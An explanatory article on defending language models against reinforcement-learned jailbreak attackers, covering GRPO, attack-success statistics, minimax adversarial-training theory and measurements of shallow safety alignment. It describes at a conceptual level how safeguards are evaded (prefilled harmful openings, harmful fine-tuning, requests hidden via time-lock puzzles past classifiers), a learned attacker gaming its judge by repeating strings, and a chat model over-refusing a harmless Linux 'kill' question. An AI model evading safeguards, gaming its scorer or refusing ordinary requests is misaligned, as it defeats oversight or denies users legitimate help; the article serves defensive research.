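# Defending language models against learned black-box jailbreak attackers

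## What a learned attacker is and what safety training does

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, like those for help building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. This is called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide the withheld help anyway. People have written jailbreaks by hand since the first chat assistants appeared, and developers have collected them and trained their models to refuse them.

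A learned attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write attacks that succeed more often. It doesn't need access to the target model's internals. It sends text, gets a reply, and uses the reply in its next round of training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes how safety training usually relies on fixed sets of attack prompts, written by human testers or generated with known techniques, which leaves the model open to an attacker that changes its approach. What safety training would need to withstand such an attacker depends on what the training changes in a model and what the attacker can learn from each reply.

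### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

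Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to a huge body of existing text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, a plant-breeding convention and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

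That further training uses two main methods, and safety training uses both. In training by demonstration, people or other models write good replies, and the model learns to predict them token by token. In safety training, these replies include refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people prefer. Lambert stresses that reinforcement learning, unlike training by demonstration, adjusts whole replies rather than single tokens and also shows the model which replies to avoid.

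Both methods make refusal more probable after text that resembles the training prompts, but neither installs a rule that checks each request. How far the effect spreads to other text has to be measured. A model might refuse a plainly worded request 9,999 times in 10,000 and refuse the same request far less often when it is worded oddly. A jailbreak attacker searches for wordings that make refusal improbable.

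### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and levels of access

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define a successful jailbreak in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt, and the model replies to that prompt. A judge, a program or model that decides whether a reply is harmful, then compares the reply with the original request. The jailbreak succeeds if the reply fulfils the original intent. The judge does not receive the transformed prompt, because its wording may no longer reveal that intent.

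Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though the two often go under the same name. An injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. An outsider often plants it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Willison, a programmer who has blogged about the subject for years, describes it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. One of his examples from 2024 is a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, in which a web page contained an instruction for a version of Claude that could operate a computer to download and launch a program. According to the teaching site Learn Prompting, an injection bypasses the developer's instructions, while a jailbreak bypasses the model's safety mechanisms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes them by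 who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, whereas in an injection a third party works against the user. The distinction matters for defence because a planted instruction may be to do something harmless in itself, like deleting a file, and training a model to recognise harmful topics does little to prevent that. However, the attack methods overlap heavily, and so does the evidence.

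How hard either attack is depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

- **Full internals.** The attacker has the weights, can watch the model's internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would move the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- **Outputs with probabilities.** The attacker can send any input and gets back the reply together with the model's scores for the possible tokens.
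- **Text only.** The attacker gets the final reply and nothing else. This is roughly the position of someone at a public chat window.

Black-box access means access without weights or gradients, so the term covers both attackers who see output probabilities and attackers who see only text. Probabilities give an attacker much more information. Suppose two prompts both draw a refusal, but the chance of a harmful reply was one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. The two refusals look the same in text, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the second prompt came much closer to succeeding. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks that exploit exposed diagnostics are so common because informative feedback makes the search efficient.

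In their tests of twelve published defences, Nasr and colleagues used a learned attacker whose score drew on the probabilities that models in the defended system gave to particular outputs. Those results are therefore stronger evidence about attackers who can see probabilities than about attackers at a chat window. Black-box attackers can still practise on a substitute model whose internals they can access, so text-only access is not a hard limit.

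### The attack loop

Adaptive attacks change in response to the particular defence they face. Nasr and colleagues describe most of them as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by how the target responds, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. A person who rewrites a prompt by hand until it works is following the same loop. Automated attacks differ from one another in what changes between rounds.

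| Attacker | What changes between tries | What carries over to a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing | The same list |
| Search | The pool of candidate prompts | Old prompts, where they still work |
| Learned attacker | The weights of the model that writes the prompts | A trained tendency to write attacks that succeed |

A fixed list is easy to run and repeat, but a developer can get a perfect score on it by training on it. A search responds to the defender, but the model that suggests candidates doesn't change, and each new request starts more or less from scratch. A learned attacker needs a lot of compute to train and can then quickly attack requests it hasn't seen before. These categories overlap in practice. The learned attacker in Nasr and colleagues' experiments also searched within each session, making five attempts and seeing the reply and score from each before writing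 the next. Its weights changed only between sessions, of which there were 32 for each test case.

Reinforcement learning turns "succeeds more often" into a quantity to maximise. Lambert gives the general objective as expected reward summed over a sequence of steps. When a single score arrives for a whole attack, the sum has one term:

J(θ) = E[ r(g, y) ]

Here θ is the attacker's weights and g is a goal drawn from some set of harmful requests. The attacker writes a prompt for g, the defender (the model under attack) produces the reply y, and r is the judge's score for that reply. E is the average over the randomness in all these steps. Training moves θ in the direction that raises J. Training the defender against this attacker would aim to lower J, which gives the minimax problem central to the theory of robust training.

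Black-box access is enough because the attacker's update doesn't use the defender's weights or depend on how the defender produced y. The update uses only r and the probability of the text the attacker wrote, which the attacker can compute from its own weights.

### What one group of attempts teaches

A common way of computing the update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Nasr and colleagues used it for their attacker. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage, a number that says how much better or worse it did than its group:

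advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If an attacker makes four attempts at one request and only the last succeeds, a judge that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure produces the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each failure a score of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, and the success a score of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Training then makes the text of the successful attempt more probable and the text of the other three less probable, in proportion to these scores.

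GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed form for pass/fail rewards in which each success gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. This is about 3.87 for one success in a group of 16, and 1 when half the attempts succeed. A single lucky success against a strong defender therefore changes the attacker's weights a lot. Wang, Basu and colleagues worry that the formula rewards a lucky guess as much as good reasoning, and an unreliable judge creates a similar problem for an attacker. If the judge marks a harmless reply as harmful in a group where a quarter of the attempts are marked as successes, the mistake gets +1.73 and training reinforces it. Nasr and colleagues saw something close to this with one defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. The attacker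 had learned to repeat a string many times because repetition raised its score, though this revealed nothing useful about the defence.

If all four attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though the scores are correct. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this effect advantage collapse. The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the model learns only from tasks with mixed results, which are at the edge of what it can currently do.

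Uniform refusal helps the defender by giving the attacker nothing to learn from, but only while the scores are exactly equal. Any observable difference between two failures can restart the learning. If the last reply is still a refusal but slightly more forthcoming, and earns 0.01, the rewards become 0, 0, 0, 0.01. The advantages are then −0.58 three times and +1.73 once, the same as for a full success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. (Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which matters only when the gap is even smaller.)

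An attacker can potentially train on anything a system reveals, such as token probabilities or a filter's confidence score. A partial answer may also help, as may a refusal that explains which part of the request triggered it. Nasr and colleagues count as feedback anything the attacker can observe by querying the system, and they note that a bare pass/fail score leaves their search attack close to random guessing. Withholding detail can therefore slow an attacker considerably, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness, and it deprives honest users of useful explanations. Nasr and colleagues would not count the delay as robustness, because they assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. They argue that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day.

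### Why a low success rate per try can mislead

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which an attack works. If an attacker tries one request 1,000 times and gets through once, the rate is 0.1% per attempt but 100% per test case, since one success is enough to count the test case as broken. A published rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Xu and colleagues add that the rate doesn't show whether an attack works reliably when repeated, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and call for different defences.

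If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, about 63% after 1,000, and more than 99% after 5,000. Better safety training that cuts p tenfold, to 0.01%, raises the number of tries needed for a 63% chance from 1,000 to 10,000, which is a real gain against a person typing prompts by hand but only a modest one against a program.

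Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the real risk can be lower than the formula predicts. An average success rate of 0.1% might come from one request in a thousand that always gets through and 999 that never do. Repeating a request would then never change the outcome, and the formula would badly overstate the risk for those 999.

Against a learned attacker, it tends to fail the other way, because p rises as the attacker learns. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker starts with a 0.1% success rate per try and doubles it after every hundred tries. After 500 tries, its chance of having succeeded at least once is about 96%, compared with 39% at the fixed rate. The attacker also keeps what it learned, so it may start the next request well above 0.1%.

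A learned attacker improves slowly at first. With a success rate of 0.1% and pass/fail rewards, a group of four attempts contains a success only about 0.4% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal. Finer feedback helps the attacker most at this stage because it can show which failed attempts came closer to success. Nasr and colleagues report a similar pattern for one of the defences they attacked. Early attempts met immediate refusals and scored uniformly low, then a handful partly got through, and the attacker rapidly refined those into a precise attack. Against other defences the score rose more smoothly. A test that stops while scores are still flat will make the defence look stronger than it is.

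### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Safety training can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, when a model responds to alarming words instead of what the user wants. Lambert gives the example of a 2023 chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program, on the grounds that harming processes or other living beings is unethical. He blames the guidelines behind the training data and the instructions developers gave the deployed models, rather than reinforcement learning itself, and notes that such refusals have since become less prominent.

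Refusing too many requests is an easy way to make a defence look good. Harmful requests are a small share of what most models receive, so even a low rate of wrongly refusing harmless ones affects many users. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a model that wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests would refuse about 100 of them for every harmful request it received. Safety training should therefore keep attack success low against an attacker that keeps learning, while the model still answers harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks made to defeat it, can miss this goal unnoticed if the tests contain only attacks.

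## What theory says about training against every possible attacker

The standard mathematical form of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Most defences targeted particular known attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, aimed at a whole class of attacks at once and wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

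min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image. S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the defender chooses to keep the loss low even under that change. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed change that fools the network, even if the attacker searches with a method not yet invented.

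Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following gradients from random starting points. As many as 100,000 starts around a single image ended at similar losses, with no outliers. Under the strongest attacks in the study, networks trained this way were still 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on small colour photographs. They acknowledged that some isolated, much worse change to an image could still exist. The guarantee requires the exact maximum, so it does not fully carry over to training that uses an estimate.

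### Which inputs are allowed

For images, S usually lets every pixel change by a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why this limit is sensible. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the label, but the new label is correct, so only changes that preserve the content are interesting. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt looked like, so S would have to contain every text the model can accept. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

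A formal claim of robustness must therefore first define the family of attacks it covers, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Narrowing that family can make proofs possible. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) considers only attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request. Its analysis suggests that protecting against strings of length M requires training on strings of length only on the order of √M. The proof covers a much simplified one-layer model doing linear regression, but experiments on five open language models were consistent with it. Training on 20-token strings cut the success rate of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The result does not apply to attackers who reword the request instead of appending to it.

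### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let an attacker model choose the prompts. The attacker A writes any prompt x, the defender D replies with y, and a judge gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1:

min over A, max over D of E[ r(x, y) ]

A harmful reply scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and a safe, useful reply can score more. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

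Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe on every prompt. Suppose it gave a harmful reply to some prompt x₀. An attacker could bring the score down to −1 by sending x₀ every time, so the equilibrium attacker, which can't improve by changing its strategy, must already achieve −1. But the defender would score at least 0 against that attacker if it refused everything. At equilibrium the defender can't improve by switching either, so no such x₀ exists.

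The argument is correct for the game it describes, but real training differs from that game in several ways. Training has to reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee that it will. Two players who keep adapting to each other may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who always choose the move that beats the opponent's last one keep cycling through the three moves. The attacker must also be able to switch to x₀. If its training never leads it to try x₀, neither model gets any training signal about x₀, and training can appear to have converged while the defender is still vulnerable to it.

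The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models sample their replies, and for sampled replies the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, if a defender answered a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, and its replies were safe and useful 60% of the time (+1) and harmful 40% of the time (−1), it would average +0.2, which satisfies the bound.

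The proof's reliance on an always-refusing defender is also a problem. To connect the theorem to their actual training, Liu and colleagues treat some extra rewards as constraints, one of which forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. The always-refusing defender violates this constraint, so the proof can no longer use that defender. A defender that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would repair the argument, but assuming that such a defender is attainable assumes most of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

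The theorem also depends on the judge. "Safe" means only that the judge gave a score of at least 0, so a harmful reply that the judge misses counts as safe. False alarms can be worse. Suppose the judge marked every reply to one prompt as harmful, including refusals. The attacker could send that prompt every time and always get −1. The pair would then be at equilibrium whatever the defender did on other prompts. Rando and colleagues report that model judges do worse than human ones, often count any non-refusal as harmful, and may be open to attack. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also idealises the scoring. It assumes an ideal reward model and derives the best that any training method could achieve from a given base model.

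### Rewards that are not exact opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker's reward should not simply be the defender's with the sign reversed. Gibberish is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, so it costs the defender reward. With reversed signs the attacker would profit from any prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish. That is too easy, and a defender trained against it learns little about real attacks. They swap the rewards for harmful and harmless requests instead:

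| Original request | The defender is rewarded for | The attacker is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting it with safe, related information | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the defender to deflect |

Both sides now get little reward for gibberish, and the attacker does best by disguising one kind of request as the other. This also makes over-refusal part of the game. Another judge checks that the rewritten prompt keeps the original's meaning.

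Work on images gives a separate reason for the attacker and defender to have different objectives. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the loss in the minimax formula is only a smooth stand-in for classification mistakes. With ten classes, suppose one change to an image leaves the network 11% confident in the correct class, 9% in a second and 10% in each of the rest. Another change leaves it 49% confident in the correct class and 51% in a wrong one. The usual loss is −log of the correct class's probability, so it is 2.21 for the first change and 0.71 for the second. An attacker maximising the loss therefore picks the first change, which the network still classifies correctly, over the second, which it gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues' attacker went wrong in a similar way when it learned to repeat a string for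 a higher score.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium, but only for "tabular" policies, which store a separate set of probabilities for every possible input. A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, so improving its reply to one prompt can spoil its reply to another. The result also depends on a penalty that keeps each model close to its starting point. For a fixed prompt, the optimum under such a penalty has a known form:

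new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a safe reply earns 1 more than a harmful one and λ is 0.1, the odds of the harmful reply fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. They don't fall to zero. Even the ideal outcome of this kind of training leaves every reply the starting model could give with some probability.

### Behaviours that keep some probability

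Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what an attacker can do with such a remainder. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad one before any prompt arrives. A prompt shifts these weights in the way evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses. Text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ moves weight to P₋. If each sentence of a well-chosen prompt contributes β units of evidence (in natural logarithms), then after n sentences the odds are

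odds of P₋ = α ÷ (1 − α) × e^(βn)

Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family. With log(1/α) = 18 and β = 5, the values change as follows.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

If safety training made the bad component another 160,000 times rarer, raising log(1/α) to 30, the halfway point would move only from 3.6 sentences to 6. The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), where ε is how far the model's average behaviour may remain from the bad component's worst guaranteed level. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(100)/β to the required length, which is less than one sentence here. Placing a protective text before the user's prompt raises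 the required length in proportion to the length of that text.

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt grows. A model that would produce harmful text once in a billion replies through scattered accidents of sampling need not contain such a component. If α is zero, the theorem doesn't apply.

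The estimates of α and β also came from stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ from a model, so they trained a copy to misbehave. The behaviours they tested were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from instructions for a weapon. Still, a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model changed its behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as the fitted curve predicted. They also found β about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training makes a behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, and that the two effects could cancel because the required length depends on log(1/α) divided by β.

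### Screening by a faster model

If a model can't be made safe on every prompt, a developer can add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts and blocks dangerous ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient classifier of this kind can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors the solver has. In the version used here, the solver must square a number many times in succession, modulo the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the primes.

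In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the encrypted request in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the hidden text, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and acts on it. If a classifier runs much faster than the model, it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

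The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist, on the speed gap, and on a model built to look for the puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that this model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real exploits. That is a fair reason for caution, though it doesn't show that any deployed model has the weakness. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier as powerful as the model, although the developer must then make that classifier trustworthy too. Nor does the proof limit safety training itself. If anything it favours such training, because Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement about harm has to be inside the model.

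### Existence and the cost of finding

One reply to impossibility results is that a successful prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Encryption relies on this difficulty, because the key exists and an attacker could in principle guess it. Mądry and colleagues made the same comparison when they proposed security against attackers limited to gradient methods. If one prompt in 10¹² worked and an attacker drew prompts at random, a million tries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Text is also hard to search. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over tokens as close to random, and in 2025 they judged that the best attacks often came from human experts.

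The reply doesn't apply to the construction of Ball and colleagues, where attack prompts take about as long to write as harmless ones. It partly applies to the result of Wolf and colleagues, because an attacker can't draw text from the hidden component P₋. But they also prove that, under an extra condition on how much the evidence varies, most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work. In practice, their misbehaving copy of the model was a good enough substitute for P₋. Making the copy required the weights of the model under attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker with only black-box access would do.

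*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how many queries search attacks needed, using jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. A program can easily send a thousand queries. A learned attacker can reduce the average further by reusing its training across many requests. If training took 100,000 queries and the trained attacker worked on 1,000 requests, the average would be 100 queries per request.

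Kaneko and Baldwin also state a minimum number of queries that every attacker must make, but it does not hold in general. If a single reply fully reveals a yes-or-no secret, their formula still gives a minimum of about ten queries for an error rate of 0.1%, when one is enough. A defender who wants to rely on attacks being hard to find would need a valid bound showing that no attacker with a given number of queries succeeds with more than a given probability. Cryptographers get such bounds by assuming that a well-studied problem, such as factoring, is hard. None of the works above identifies a comparable problem that a jailbreak attacker would have to solve.

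### What has to be measured

To apply Wolf and colleagues' formula to a current model, we need α and β for the behaviours that matter, and theory doesn't give us either value. We also need measurements inside models to find out whether safety training removes a harmful component or only makes it improbable in the first few tokens of a reply.

To test whether joint training reached the equilibrium the theorem describes, researchers can freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker gets the judge to score replies as harmful more often than the old one did, the original pair was not at equilibrium. If it fails, the pair may still not be at equilibrium, because the test covers only one starting model and budget, and a stronger attacker might still succeed.

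## Measurements of how deep safety training reaches

Safety training could make harmful text improbable throughout a reply or mainly at its opening. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these cases, because the model refuses at the start and never produces the later text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested the later text directly and found that training had little effect there. They called this shallow safety alignment, and most later work on the question starts from their measurements.

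### Comparing a model with its base, token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the pretrained base models they came from. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Then they gave the chat model and its base the same instruction and the same first part of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

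D(k) = Σ over v of P_aligned(v | x, y<k) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y<k) ÷ P_base(v | x, y<k) ]

Here x is the instruction, y<k is the part of the answer before position k, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the two models make identical predictions, D(k) is zero. If, at the start of a reply, the chat model gives 96% to a token that opens a refusal and 4% to one that opens an answer, while the base model gives them 4% and 96%, D(k) is about 2.9. If the chat model later splits two tokens 50–50 and the base model splits them 55–45, D(k) is about 0.005.

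For both pairs of models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured the same curve on Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5, still well above zero. Shallowness is therefore a matter of degree. Some of the remaining divergence may be unrelated to safety, because chat models also differ from their base models in tone and formatting.

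Another test by Qi and colleagues shows why changing the opening of a reply can be enough to prevent most harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions. The researchers put refusal openings like these at the start of the base models' replies and let the models continue. This reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Without a supplied opening, the rates for the chat versions were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma.

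The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to do what they refused. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all of its measured safety by making a refusal opening likely. This test alone shows only that the shortcut would work, and the evidence that models learn it during safety training comes from the KL curve.

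The same shortcut fails when the reply already begins with harmful text. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output for 42.1% of the instructions when its reply began with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when it began with the first 40. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write demonstrations have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the scorer rates the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare for the scorer to penalise what follows them.

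### Two attempted repairs

Qi and colleagues' first fix was to add the missing training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions mixed with 256 recovery examples, each made up of a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer, and an abrupt refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and the rest of the time it followed 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. The share of test instructions that led to harmful output changed as follows:

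| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix optimised with gradients (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix optimised with gradients (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

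The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, and the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gains were largest where the test most resembled the training examples. Attacks using optimised suffixes, which attackers tune to make an agreeable opening likely, still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the instructions.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed that the improvement on harmful openings came from the recovery examples rather than from extra safety training in general. When they fine-tuned the same model on plain refusals, it still gave harmful output for 75.3% of instructions when the reply began with 25 harmful tokens. With recovery examples, the figure was 3.8%.

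The other repair concerned fine-tuning, the further training that customers of some AI companies can run on a model with their own data. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples took Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% harmful replies to 87.9%, and that these steps changed the first few tokens most. They therefore wrote a training objective that resists changes there. Each token's usual update gets a weight

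w = 2 × σ( β × log [ P_original(token) ÷ P_new(token) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strictness. The weight starts at 1. If training has made a token ten times more probable than it was in the original model, the weight has dropped to about 0.02 for β = 2, the value they used for tokens two to five. For later tokens they used β = 0.1, and the weight is still about 0.89.

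After complete fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with the constrained one. Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation dataset raised the harmful share to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% under the constraint. The main drawback was lower accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where the constrained Llama model reached 37.4% and the unconstrained one 41.7%. The constraint protects a model only while its provider controls the fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can train without it. It also does not address attackers who only send prompts. The result is relevant here because keeping five tokens nearly unchanged preserved most of the measured safety.

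### Why training changes the opening most

Bach and colleagues look for the cause in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. They give two reasons to expect stronger gradients for early tokens. First, the dependency chains behind an early token are shorter, so its gradient is less diluted. Second, early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

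It is plausible that safety training is left unfinished, but the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Bach and colleagues detect unfinished training by counting "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 of these early in a reply and 35 later, mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Because probabilities sum to one, any two models that differ must each favour some tokens, so the count would be zero only if training had changed nothing. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

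Penalising tokens the base model favours, at every step of a reply, cut harmful output after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on general benchmarks. Pushing a model away from its base late in a reply therefore does protect it, though this doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to do so. Building the penalty into training cut harmful output after a harmful opening from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

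Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes autoregressive consistency, meaning that once a reply is under way, the base model is confident about how it will continue. Formally, for any small ε there is a position t* after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

1. When one token has almost all the probability, small changes to the model's raw scores barely move the probabilities. The squared size of the matrix that describes this sensitivity is below 2ε.
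2. If a change in the weights can move the scores at no more than some rate C, it can move the late probabilities at a rate of at most C√(2ε).
3. The loss is built from one term per token, both in training by demonstration and in direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The terms after t* therefore contribute little to the gradient.
4. A small update leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the same reasoning applies to the next update, and so on.

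After a fixed number of updates the late predictions remain close to the base model's, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues measured.

The first assumption does not hold literally for the models tested. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound in step 1 is 1, which every possible prediction satisfies, so the theorem gives no information. Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. That version still implies that training on demonstrations changes the predictions of late tokens more slowly, though still considerably, because the size of the gradient on the correct token's score equals one minus the token's current probability. It is 0.99 for a refusal's first token at 1% and 0.5 for a later token at 50%. The theorem also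 requires smaller steps as the number of updates grows, which caps the total change in the weights and so already limits how much any prediction can change.

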